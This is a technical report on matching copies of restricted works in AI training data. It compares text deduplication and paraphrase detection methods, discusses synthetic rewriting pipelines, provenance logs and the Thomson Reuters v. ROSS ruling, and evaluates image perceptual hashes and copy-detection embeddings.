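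*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) comes closer to what enforcement needs. Its index covers more than 30 billion documents in production and lets developers withdraw a dataset, for example after a licence complaint. In a test with ten billion entries, withdrawal took between 2 milliseconds and about six minutes. But withdrawing a dataset also deletes its entries from the index that screens new material. If the developer withdraws the newspaper's articles and next month's crawl brings in the aggregator's copies, the program will treat them as new. An enforcement index would have to keep those entries and use them to block copies.

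### Measured accuracy

Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025), in *LSHBloom*, ran the main deduplication methods on the same test. They made duplicates from scientific papers available both as web pages and as PDFs, either by extracting the text of the same paper with different software or by cutting papers short at random. They tuned each method on 24,000 documents and tested it on sets of 50,000 that contained between 10% and 90% duplicates.

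| Method | What it compares | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MinHash with banding | Signatures of whole documents | 0.7 to 0.9 | Highest |
| LSHBloom | The same signatures, with a Bloom filter for each band | 0.7 to 0.9 | Very slightly lower |
| DataComp-LM and Dolma-Ngram | Each document's 5-word runs with those of the whole collection | Highest | Lower, especially when duplicates are rare |
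| Dolma, by paragraph | Whole paragraphs | Below 0.4 | Close to MinHash |
| CCNet | Text between line breaks | Far below MinHash | Lower |

The best cut-off for MinHash in this test was 0.5, and stricter ones gave worse results, so the usual 0.8 may be too strict even for copies that nobody edited on purpose. The best shingle was a single word, so the program compared only the documents' vocabularies. This may work well for scientific papers on different subjects. But two newspapers' reports of the same flood would share many words, so this setting could produce false matches in the cases that matter for copyright.

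MinHash's precision would also be lower on a crawl, where copies of restricted works are much rarer than duplicates are in any of these test sets. The test contained no rewritten sentences or quotations inside other pages, and Khan and colleagues say it mainly covers the kinds of duplication that web scraping produces.

LSHBloom's main advantage is that it takes less time and disk space. On 39 million papers it took 3 hours and 11 gigabytes, compared with 37 hours and more than 200 gigabytes for ordinary MinHash. The DataComp-LM method needed almost 3 hours for 50,000 documents.

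### Containment and longest matches

Jaccard similarity is a poor measure for quotations because any other text on the page lowers the score. Containment avoids this by measuring the share of the original work's shingles that also occur on the page. For the page that quotes 250 words of the flood article, containment is 246/496, or 0.50, compared with a Jaccard similarity of 0.20. The whole article on a 1,000-word page scores 1, and the copy with one word in 20 changed scores 0.75.

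After removing duplicates from his Polish collection at a cut-off of 0.8, Kocur set aside 2,944 documents for testing and checked how many of their 5-word shingles still occurred somewhere in the training documents. For 51 documents, at least 90% did. These were mostly the same newspaper issues under neighbouring catalogue numbers, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, and the same book scanned by two libraries. In total he moved 180 documents, about 6% of the sample, because at least half of their shingles occurred in the training set. Because his test pooled the shingles of the entire training set, some of the lower scores may come from stock phrases in many different documents rather than from one copy.

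Developers already use containment to keep test questions out of training data, since a model that has seen the questions gets an inflated score. Reflection removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-token runs in any test item. Developers could check for restricted works the same way by using them in place of the test items. If each word counts as one token, the rule would catch the 250-word quotation, which contains 49% of the article's runs. It would narrowly catch the copy with one word in 20 changed, which contains 34%. The share falls to about 13% with one word in 15 changed, and almost no runs survive with one in 13 changed.

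A percentage rule also depends on the length of the work. A 30% limit is about 160 words of the flood article but about 27,000 words of a 90,000-word novel, so a website could post several chapters without reaching it. A registry could list each chapter separately, but the developer would still have to decide how long a quotation must be before it counts as a match.

Longest-match measures look for one continuous passage that two texts share. Exact alignment takes too long for a web crawl, so *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut called winnowing. The program hashes every shingle in a document, slides a window along the hashes, and stores the smallest hash in each window together with its position. With 5-word shingles and windows of ten hashes, any two texts that share a run of at least 14 words will have at least one stored hash in common, although the program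 stores only about a fifth of the hashes.

The program then looks for chains of matching fingerprints that appear in the same order and at nearly the same spacing in both texts. This separates a passage quoted in a blog from scattered matches on common phrases. In the copy with one word in 20 changed, each stretch of 19 untouched words contributes at least one fingerprint, so the matches form a chain through the whole article.

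Olsen and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and 171 million web pages. For each collection they made 1,000 texts that each contained about half a page from one of its documents, with changes such as broken hyphenation and different capital letters, inside unrelated material. They made another 1,000 texts that resembled a document in the collection but shared no passage longer than a sentence or two. The chain method separated the two groups almost perfectly on all three collections and found 99% of the copies without a false match. On web pages, counting shared fingerprints without checking their order reached 68% precision at the same recall, and MinHash reached 50%, which is no better than guessing on this test.

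This is strong evidence that the chain method can find long quotations, but the test counts some copies as non-copies. To make the 1,000 texts without a shared passage, the team shuffled pieces of a real document and had a language model paraphrase others. A newspaper might well regard such texts as disguised copies of its articles, and the chain method scores well partly because it rejects them. All three collections were in English, and the main results cover only passages of about half a page.

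Containment and chains take more computing resources than banding. A MinHash index such as PUFFER's stores 16 eight-byte numbers, or 128 bytes, per document. Storing every 5-word shingle of the flood article in the same way takes about 4 kilobytes, roughly 31 times as much, though winnowing reduces this considerably. Olsen and colleagues needed about 570 hours of processor time to index the 171 million web pages. If processing time grows in proportion to the number of documents, indexing the 97 billion that Reflection had left after exact hashing would take roughly 320,000 hours, or a little over a day on 10,000 processor cores. That is affordable for a company that trains large models. The company could also index only the restricted works and check each crawled page against them, which would need far less storage.

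### Scans, spelling and file formats

Software, rather than human editing, causes many of the differences between copies. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text, is probably the most damaging. Kocur corrected passages from the scanned Polish texts by hand and found that 4.7% of the words were wrong in the passages he could read. That is almost the same rate as in the edited flood article. If the errors were evenly spread, a scan's similarity to the original could drop to about 0.6 without any editing. Two separate scans of the same article, each with its own errors, could drop to a similarity to each other of about a third. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers similarity less, and two of his passages had none.

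Nine of the 20 passages were too corrupt to correct. In some of them, the software had read across two newspaper columns and mixed their lines together. Every word in such a text may be right, but few runs of words longer than a line stay intact, so shingles and chains both fail. This especially affects old newspapers, whose archives often exist only as scans.

Spelling reforms have a similar effect. Polish texts of the period often have *komisya* where modern ones have *komisja*. Kocur's collection includes both modernised transcriptions and scans in the old spelling, and he reports that his shingle comparison fails to match two such editions of the same work. Converting everything to modern spelling before matching would help, but it needs rules for each language. British and American versions of an English article cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

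File formats can interfere with matching even when no scan is involved. PDF files can contain words split at the end of a line and ligatures, which are single characters that stand for letter pairs such as "fi". Wrong character encodings garble accented letters and punctuation. Dahir found repairable errors of this kind in 56% of the Somali documents he processed. A program that repairs them before it computes shingles loses little accuracy, but one that doesn't may treat the web page and the PDF of the same article as different texts.

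Idahl and colleagues matched their German university documents against other large collections and found few matches between formats. About 8% of their PDFs had a possible near-duplicate in a PDF collection, but only 1.6% had one in a collection of web pages. Universities may rarely publish the same text in both formats, or text extraction may prevent some copies from being matched. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

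The developer's software has to clean the crawled page in the same way that the rights holder cleans its own copy, so more careful cleaning by the rights holder alone cannot solve this. Yang and colleagues list the treatment of text before hashing, the boundaries between documents, the choice of shingle and the number of bands among the settings that determine what an index can detect, and they keep these settings fixed for as long as they use the index. A newspaper that sent a developer only the MinHash signatures of its articles would therefore get useful matches only if both had agreed beforehand on the cleaning steps, the shingles and the hash functions. Otherwise it would have to hand over the articles themselves.

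## Matching paraphrased and machine-rewritten text

Careful cleaning helps only when the original words survive. Suppose a website rewrites "The river rose four metres overnight near the bridge" as "Overnight, water levels by the bridge climbed by four metres." A reporter at a rival newspaper, who has seen neither sentence, writes "Near the bridge, the river had risen four metres by morning." The table shows how many runs of words each new sentence shares with the original, out of all the different runs that appear in either sentence.

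| Length of run | Website's paraphrase | Rival's own sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 words | 0 of 11 | 0 of 12 |
| 3 words | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| 2 words | 2 of 15 | 4 of 14 |
| 1 word | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

A program that uses 5-word shingles finds no connection in either case. With shorter runs it finds some overlap, but the rival's sentence then looks more like a copy than the paraphrase does. Other wordings would give other counts, but only the paraphraser has a reason to avoid the original words.

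Heavy paraphrasing now takes very little time. *PTEB* (2025), a study of how well text-matching models cope with rewording, used the language model Gemma 3 to paraphrase short texts in 0.27 seconds each. The paraphrases scored 4.26 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, although their normalised edit distance from the originals was 0.81, which means that most of the text had changed. Gemma 3 gave that score itself, but three other models also rated the similarity high.

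### Comparing meaning

To recognise a paraphrase, a program has to compare what two texts mean. It does this by comparing their text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each text. Developers train the network on pairs of texts that mean the same thing, adjusting it until such pairs get similar lists and unrelated texts get different ones.

The usual measure of similarity between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. The program multiplies the lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings often have about a thousand numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the flood article gets (3, 4, 0), its paraphrase (4, 3, 0) and a weather forecast for the same town (0, 3, 4). Each list has length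 5. The article scores (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96 with the paraphrase and (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48 with the forecast. With a cut-off of 0.9, the program would report the paraphrase and ignore the forecast.

Checking a billion pages against a million restricted articles this way would take a million billion comparisons. Nearest-neighbour search avoids most of them. An index sorts the embeddings into regions, and the program searches only the few regions closest to the page. This is fast, but it misses a match whose embedding is in a region the program skipped. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes 4 kilobytes, about as much as all the 5-word shingles of the flood article.

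A single embedding for a whole page also blends everything on it. If a travel blog puts three paraphrased paragraphs of the flood article into a long post about river cruises, the embedding will mostly reflect the cruises. Programs therefore often split pages into paragraphs or sentences and embed each one, which multiplies the number of embeddings to store and search.

Some embedding models also learn from translated sentence pairs, so a Hungarian version of the article can have an embedding close to that of the English one. Matching by meaning has its clearest legal use with translations, because copyright generally covers them and shingle matching cannot find them.

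### Accuracy on machine paraphrases

PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions, tested these methods in 2025. To build the test data, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*) paired scientific papers with the paper closest to each in subject. They then replaced some paragraphs of the second paper with paragraphs from the first, paraphrased by one of three language models. Most prompts only asked for a paraphrase, but others asked the model to reuse as few of the original words as possible or to fit the text to the paragraph before it. The detector received both papers and had to find the copied paragraphs and their sources.

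Four teams took part, and the organisers added four methods. One of these looks for overlapping runs of words, as PAN's 2012 baseline did. The other three embed each paragraph and report the closest pairs above a cut-off. The organisers also ran most of the methods on an older PAN dataset. The figures below give every passage equal weight, whatever its length.

| Method | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
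| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping word runs | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Linq, an embedding model built for search | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 embeddings | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Best team (averaged word embeddings) | 0.46 | 0.45 | not run | not run |

Word matching missed about 95% of the machine paraphrases. Linq found 83% of them, but more than half of what it reported was wrong. When the organisers weighted passages by length, Linq's precision rose to 0.58 and its recall stayed about the same.

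These numbers probably overstate how well the method would work for enforcement. The detector was given the pairs of papers to compare, while a developer would have to find the source among millions of restricted works. About 70% of the paper pairs in the test contained copied paragraphs. On a web crawl the share would be tiny, which would lower precision further. The cut-offs also came from training data of the same kind as the test data. On the older dataset, where copied passages were often only a sentence or less, Linq found 42% of them, and one team's recall fell from 0.56 to 0.04. The organisers conclude that none of the methods is robust to a change of data. The test also covered only scientific papers and included no translations.

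Most methods found fewer copies when the prompt was more elaborate. Mistral's paraphrases were the easiest to detect. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect this is because Mistral was the smallest of the three models and paraphrased less well. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current model's paraphrases would probably be harder to detect.

### Two reports of one flood

Better embeddings may not fix the low precision. The rival newspaper's independent report gives the same facts as a reworded copy of the flood article, so even a perfect measure of meaning would score the two texts about the same.

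The PAN data include a similar case. In some pairs of papers, a language model had reworded paragraphs of the second paper without using the first. These paragraphs were on a similar subject but copied nothing from the first paper, so any match was a false positive. The teams' programs flagged them less often than real copies, but the Qwen2 and Llama embeddings flagged them more often, with Llama doing so about twice as often. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to the pairing, since any two papers on related subjects already have a lot in common.

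Raising the cut-off can protect the rival's report, but it also lets through looser paraphrases. A better approach would be to look for features that are less likely to recur by chance. Somebody who rewrites an article sentence by sentence usually keeps the order of the details, the quotations, and sometimes the mistakes. A program could embed each sentence and look for a long chain of matches in the same order, much as the chain method does with exact wording. But two reporters at the same press conference may also produce similar chains, because news stories tend to put the most important facts first. Greiner-Petter and colleagues expect that detectors will have to use structure and chains of reasoning, and they plan to redesign the competition accordingly.

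### Semantic deduplication

Developers already use embeddings to remove redundant training data. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM × DATA*, list clustering by embedding as a standard type of deduplication, alongside exact matching and hashing. The best-known method is SemDeDup, which researchers at Meta and Stanford published in 2023. It works in four steps:

1. Embed every item with an existing model.
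2. Group the embeddings into clusters of similar items.
3. Compare the items within each cluster and link those whose cosine similarity exceeds a cut-off.
4. Keep one item from each linked group, the one furthest from the centre of the cluster, and drop the others.

Clustering makes the comparison practical because the program compares only documents in the same cluster. If it divides a billion documents into 100,000 equal clusters, it compares about 5 trillion pairs, 100,000 times fewer than without clusters. However, it misses similar documents that fall into neighbouring clusters.

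SemDeDup would probably group the rival's report with the paraphrase, so for enforcement its output is at best a list of candidates that a person or a slower program would have to check.

### Rewriting as a production step

So far outsiders have done the paraphrasing, but increasingly developers do it themselves. In 2024 researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon published WRAP, a method in which a language model rewrites web pages and another model trains on both the originals and the rewrites. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) applied two variants to Common Crawl pages, with one prompt for rewriting them in clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia and another for turning their content into questions and answers.

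Under the second prompt, the flood sentence might become "How far did the river rise near the bridge? It rose by four metres overnight." Developers rephrase pages to get more learning out of each one, since good web text is running short. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes rephrasing as a practical way to produce data at the scale of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and names xAI and the Chinese developer behind Kimi among those building ever larger collections of rephrased text.

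The collections have grown quickly. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, released at the end of 2024, contained about 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion for the model Trinity Large, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text. If each rewrite were about 700 tokens long, that would be more than nine billion documents. DatologyAI selected high-quality pages as seeds, then changed their style or their format, for example to questions and answers. A quality filter is likely to pick professionally edited news articles.

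*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a smaller dataset of 486 billion tokens. To choose the recipe, the researchers varied the prompt, the rewriting model and the source pages, and trained a small model from scratch on 21 billion tokens for each combination. They then used the winning recipe to produce the full dataset.

One page can also produce many rewrites. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote each document several times as a Wikipedia article, with some randomness in the wording. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the source collection, so they probably lost a good deal of detail. If the aggregator's copy of the flood article gets past the check, the training set may contain ten differently worded versions of it, and no shingle method will connect them to the newspaper.

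### Checking before the rewrite

A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by checking pages before it rewrites them. The aggregator's copy still has the newspaper's words then, so the chain method should find it. After the rewrite, the developer has to rely on embeddings, and Linq was wrong more often than right on the PAN data. Checking early also avoids rewriting pages that the developer would have to discard. In the EU, the order also matters legally, because the reservation already applies to the downloaded copy.

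A check can still miss something, and a rights holder may object only after the rewriting. For these cases the developer needs a provenance log, a record that links each rewritten document to the page it came from. To be useful in a dispute, the log would have to keep roughly the following:

| Entry | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Web address and date of the download | Finding every rewrite of pages from one site |
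| Restriction signals found at that time, including "none" | Showing whether the developer ignored a restriction |
| A hash and a MinHash signature of the extracted text | Matching the source page against a work the rights holder supplies, even when it appeared on someone else's site |
| Result of the check against restricted works, and the version of the list | Showing which pages need another check when the list grows |
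| Rewriting model, prompt and an identifier for each output | Finding all the rewrites of one page |
| The training mixes that include each output | Telling which finished models used it |

The signature is the important entry for the flood article because the aggregator's record doesn't include the newspaper's address, so a search by address would find nothing. If the newspaper provides its text, the developer can compute a signature with the same settings and look for similar ones, although the limits of MinHash for edited or excerpted copies still apply. Keeping the whole source text would allow a better comparison, but Article 4 lets a developer keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and it is unclear how long that is for a log.

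Storage is a weak reason for not keeping a record that links each rewrite to its source. Even at a generous kilobyte per rewrite, records for nine billion rewrites need about 9 terabytes, roughly a third of the space the rewritten text takes up. Carrying the source identifiers through every later step is harder. The pipeline in the megadocs paper, for example, shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into fixed-length pieces, so a single training sequence can contain text from several sources.

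A log cannot help with text that has no source page. *BeyondWeb* distinguishes rephrasing from what it calls the generator-driven approach, where a model writes training data from scratch in response to a prompt. If such a model learned the flood story during its own training and retells it, the log can only record which model wrote the text. Showing that the article was in that model's training data would then depend on testing the finished model, which paraphrase also makes harder.

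### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

An American case shows what a court can do when the rewritten text and its source both still exist. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone can use freely. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, a competing service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of an opinion's legal points, written by Westlaw's editors.

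The two sides disagreed about how much rewriting had taken place. According to the district court's 2023 opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Thomson Reuters called the questions "essentially headnotes with question marks at the end". ROSS said that lawyers had drafted the questions but admitted that the headnotes had influenced them.

Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the court, so a question that resembles a headnote might simply resemble the court's opinion. The trial judge therefore compared each memo question with both the headnote and the opinion, starting from 2,830 headnotes that ROSS's own expert had identified. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

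The same comparison would help with the flood story. If the newspaper and its rival both worked from a fire service statement, a disputed text that follows the newspaper's wording where the newspaper departs from the statement is probably a copy of the newspaper's story. A program could do a first pass, but a judge read these examples individually, and many news stories have no common source.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS had argued that it used the headnotes only inside a training process and never showed them to users. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks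 Past the Model*, the court focused on the purpose of the product instead. Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions but chose the headnotes because they were faster to use. The court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying".

The ruling leaves the main question about language models open. ROSS's system returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new, and the court noted that it was not generative AI. The trial judge had made the same reservation in 2025, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. A developer of a general-purpose model can argue that its purpose differs from the newspaper's and that, unlike ROSS, it is not trying to replace one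 particular publication. The newspaper can reply that a chatbot that answers questions about the flood competes with it.

Madigan (2026), in a post for the rights-holder group Copyright Alliance, argues that the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* should worry generative AI defendants. Brinsa thinks the holding does not reach systems like ChatGPT, but that the court's method may. Lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

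The court also did not decide how far a rewrite must depart from its source before it stops being a copy. On appeal, ROSS no longer disputed that LegalEase had copied the headnotes, or that ROSS was responsible for LegalEase's actions. Both points matter for rephrased web data, where a specialist company may do the rewriting and the result may be much further from the original than a question based on a headnote. A judge could see the copying in the 2,243 questions by reading them alongside the headnotes. For a Wikipedia-style rewrite of the flood article, a court might need the provenance log to know which two texts to compare.

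## Matching re-encoded and cropped images, audio and video

When a travel blogger saves a newspaper's press photograph and uploads it again, the blog's software writes a new file with different bytes. The exact hashes of the two files therefore don't match, even though a reader could not tell the pictures apart. To find the copy, a program has to compare how the pictures look. The method that takes the least compute is a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image so that similar images get similar codes.

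### How pHash works

pHash is a widely used perceptual hash that reduces any picture to 64 bits. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, a paper on a large image dataset, describe the version they used:

1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 1,024 brightness values as 1,024 weights. Each weight shows how strongly the picture contains one particular pattern of light and dark waves.
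3. Keep the 64 weights for the broadest waves (the low frequencies) and drop the rest, which describe finer detail.
4. Find the median of these 64 weights. Write a 1 for each weight above it and a 0 for each of the others.

The program compares two pictures by their Hamming distance, the number of positions where their bits differ. The distance should be near 0 for copies and near 32 for unrelated pictures, whose bits each have about an even chance of agreeing.

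A row of four brightness values can show what different edits do. Suppose the press photograph has, from left to right, dark water (2), the bright boat (8), lighter water (3) and a dark river bank (1). The weight of wave *k* is the sum of the four values, each multiplied by cos(π*k*(*n* + ½)/4), where *n* runs from 0 at the left to 3 at the right. For simplicity, a positive weight gives a 1 and a negative weight a 0.

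| Version | Brightness, left to right | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2, 8, 3, 1 | 2.8 | −5.7 | −4.2 | 1 0 0 |
| Recompressed, boat slightly darker | 2, 7, 3, 1 | 2.5 | −4.9 | −3.3 | 1 0 0 |
| Mirrored | 1, 3, 8, 2 | −2.8 | −5.7 | 4.2 | 0 0 1 |
| Left quarter cut off, rest stretched to fit | 8, 4.7, 2.3, 1 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 1 1 |

Recompression changes the weights slightly but not their signs. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, which pHash ignores. Resizing also has little effect, because pHash first shrinks every version to the same small grid.

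Mirroring reverses the sign of the weight for every odd-numbered wave, because these waves are light on one side where they are dark on the other. Half of the 64 weights in the full hash belong to odd-numbered waves, so a mirrored copy should differ from the original in about 32 bits, as many as an unrelated picture. Cropping moves the boat within the frame, so it lines up with a different part of each wave. A smaller shift is enough to change the bit for a narrower wave.

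### Measured distances for pHash and PDQ

Meta's PDQ also uses the discrete cosine transform, but it starts from a 64 × 64 grid and keeps 256 bits. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to produce 96 bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, altered 250,000 photographs from Flickr in seven ways and compared each altered version with its original. The table gives the average share of bits that changed.

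| Change | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved as JPEG at quality 30 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlarged to 150% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Windows thumbnail, 96 × 96 pixels | 2.5% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cut from each side | 16.9% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 26.6% | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirrored | 49.0% | 49.8% | 28.2% |
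| Unrelated photograph | 49.0% | 50.0% | 49.7% |

pHash would therefore find the blogger's smaller, recompressed copy easily. It would not recognise a mirrored copy at all, as the arithmetic predicts. PDQ is more sensitive than pHash to small crops: trimming 5% from each side changes about 83 of its 256 bits. Meta's video tool vPDQ, which compares frames by their PDQ hashes, accepts a distance of at most 31.

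A looser cut-off would catch more crops, but also more unrelated pictures. The 5% crop changes about 11 pHash bits on average, while McKeown and Buchanan found at least one pair that differed in only 6 bits among roughly 50 million random pairs of photographs. PDQ's longer code leaves more room to loosen the cut-off, because the distances between unrelated photographs cluster tightly around 128 bits. But the test used only light crops, and somebody who cuts the boat out of the wider scene removes far more than 5%.

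### PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA is a Microsoft hash that many platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has not published the full method, but according to Steinebach's *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024), PhotoDNA probably shrinks the picture to 26 × 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, which gives 144 numbers from 0 to 255 for the whole picture. The usual way to compare two pictures is to measure the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers.

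Steinebach tested 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, each at most 400 pixels long. He cropped them by removing pixels from the top and left. The first four result columns show the share of altered copies that fell within each cut-off.

| Cut-off | JPEG at quality 30 | 4 rows and columns removed | 9 removed | 19 removed | Photographs with a false match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
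| 150 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 85.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 250 | 100% | 99.95% | 98.9% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

He suggests a cut-off between 150 and 175, at which PhotoDNA handles compression and scaling very well. It finds only 16.5% of copies missing nine rows and columns at a cut-off of 150, and about 56% at 175. He also doubts a widely repeated claim that fewer than one in a trillion matches are false, and suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. A test on 2,000 photographs cannot confirm or refute such a rate, but photographs from the same series sometimes got similar hashes. In a collection of 160,000 images, the second-closest pair he found seemed to be two shots taken moments apart.

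### Copy-detection embeddings

Copy-detection embeddings work like text embeddings, except that the network learns to place altered copies of the same item close together. SSCD, which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, developed at Meta, is a common choice. Its training needs no labels, because the training program makes the copies itself:

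1. Take a photograph and produce altered versions of it, for instance by cropping, recolouring or blending it with another picture.
2. Compute an embedding for each version.
3. Adjust the network so that versions of the same photograph get similar embeddings and different photographs get different ones.
4. Add a term to the training objective that pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbours, which spreads the embeddings evenly.

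The fourth step makes it easier to choose one cut-off for all kinds of picture. Without it, some kinds might be so close together that a cut-off suited to street scenes would produce false matches among portraits. On a standard test, SSCD scored 48 percentage points higher than SimCLR, an earlier network trained in a similar way but to recognise what pictures show.

A general image embedding may place a press photograph of a boat close to another photographer's picture of the same boat. A matcher used to enforce restrictions should distinguish the two pictures and still recognise a crop of either one.

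### Both methods on a real training set

MONET, which the company Jasper published in 2026, is an open dataset for training image generators, and its makers used both pHash and SSCD. Aubin and colleagues began with 2.9 billion pairs of images and captions, most of them from lists built on Common Crawl, and ended with 103.8 million. Filters for resolution and visual appeal removed most of the rest before any matching took place. The later steps ran in this order:

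| Step | Images removed |
| --- | --- |
| Same web address or matching pHash, within each source | about 19.7 million |
| Safety filters | about 2.5 million |
| Matching pHash, between sources | 1.94 million |
| SSCD similarity of 0.75 or more | 5.22 million |
| Too small | 1.86 million |
| Web address on a blocklist of stock-photo sites | 2.42 million |
| Watermark detectors | 3.36 million |

pHash removed copies that differed only in compression or scaling. For crops, flips and colour shifts, Aubin and colleagues found no reliable cut-off, because the distances between such copies overlapped with those between unrelated images. False matches also appeared at a distance of just one bit. For example, pHash grouped a shoe with an SD card because both were centred on a white background.

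SSCD then found 5.22 million near-duplicates that pHash had missed. For each image, the program retrieved the 64 most similar embeddings and linked every pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Pizzi and colleagues recommend that cut-off because it gave 90% precision on their benchmark. When Aubin and colleagues inspected samples by hand, the pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, and those below it were related but different pictures. The program kept the image with the best resolution and visual quality from each linked group.

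Exceptions included two bar charts with different data but the same template, which scored 0.92, and two quotation cards with the same portrait but different words, which scored 0.91. Such errors could cause a restriction on one newspaper's chart to block charts that other publishers made with the same software.

The blocklist removed any image whose web address contained the name of a known stock-photo company or picture agency. Dreamstime accounted for 1.45 million of the 2.42 million removals, Shutterstock for about 225,000 and Getty for about 175,000. Only 6,428 of the removed images were from Reuters, 4,956 from AFP and 28 from AP Images. News agencies sell their pictures to newspapers, so most copies are probably on the newspapers' own sites, where this filter misses them.

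After the blocklist had run, the watermark detectors flagged another 3.36 million images, more than the blocklist had removed. A detector from Jasper found 2.70 million of them, and a public one from LAION found the other 0.66 million. Many may be stock photographs reposted elsewhere with the stock company's mark still on them. But the figure is at best a rough upper limit on such copies, because photographers and websites also add marks, and because Aubin and colleagues set the detectors to remove doubtful images. The detectors miss copies without a mark. Most of the Unsplash and Pexels images on the blocklist had no mark, and some of Getty's had none either.

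Running deduplication before the blocklist probably let some restricted copies through. When SSCD linked a photograph on Getty's site with a larger copy on a blog, the program kept the blog's copy, and the blocklist then had no Getty address to act on. A developer could avoid this by keeping the address of every image in a linked group and dropping the whole group if any address belonged to a restricted source. This would also remove copies from sites that had declared no restrictions, at least where the crawl contained the restricted copy too. False matches would do more damage, however, because one wrong link could remove a whole group of unrelated pictures.

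Deduplication took only about 2% to 3% of the 175,000 hours of graphics-processor time that the dataset required, while writing new captions took 79%. Jasper has also published the SSCD embeddings and a search index for them, so a photographer can compute the embedding of her own picture and look for copies in the dataset.

Neither method can trace a picture that a developer has generated from a description. About 13% of the images in MONET are synthetic, and some were generated from captions that models had written for the collected photographs. A model could describe the press photograph as a rescue boat on a flooded river at dusk, and an image generator could then draw that scene. This is the visual equivalent of rewriting an article. If the two pictures share only a subject, a matcher should not link them.

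### The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge

The benchmark behind SSCD's recommended cut-off comes from a competition that Meta ran in 2021 with more than 200 participants. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Entrants received a million reference images and another million for training. In the final phase they had to match 50,000 new query images, of which 10,000 were altered copies of a reference image and 40,000 had no source. Software made about 60% of the altered copies, using up to six transformations each, and people edited the rest by hand.

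The competition had two tracks. In the descriptor track, entrants had to reduce every image to 256 numbers, and the organisers measured the distance between these lists. In the matching track, entrants could use any method, including comparing two images region by region. Both tracks were scored by micro-average precision, which ranks the proposed matches for all queries in a single list by confidence, then averages the precision at each true match, counting missed matches as zero. A high score therefore requires confidence values that are comparable across images. The winners scored 0.83 in the matching track and 0.64 in the descriptor track.

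Papakipos and colleagues also estimated how much each type of edit lowered the results. Flips and changes of shape cost most teams almost nothing, provided that their training had included them. Severe crops, and pictures pasted into other pictures, cost the most:

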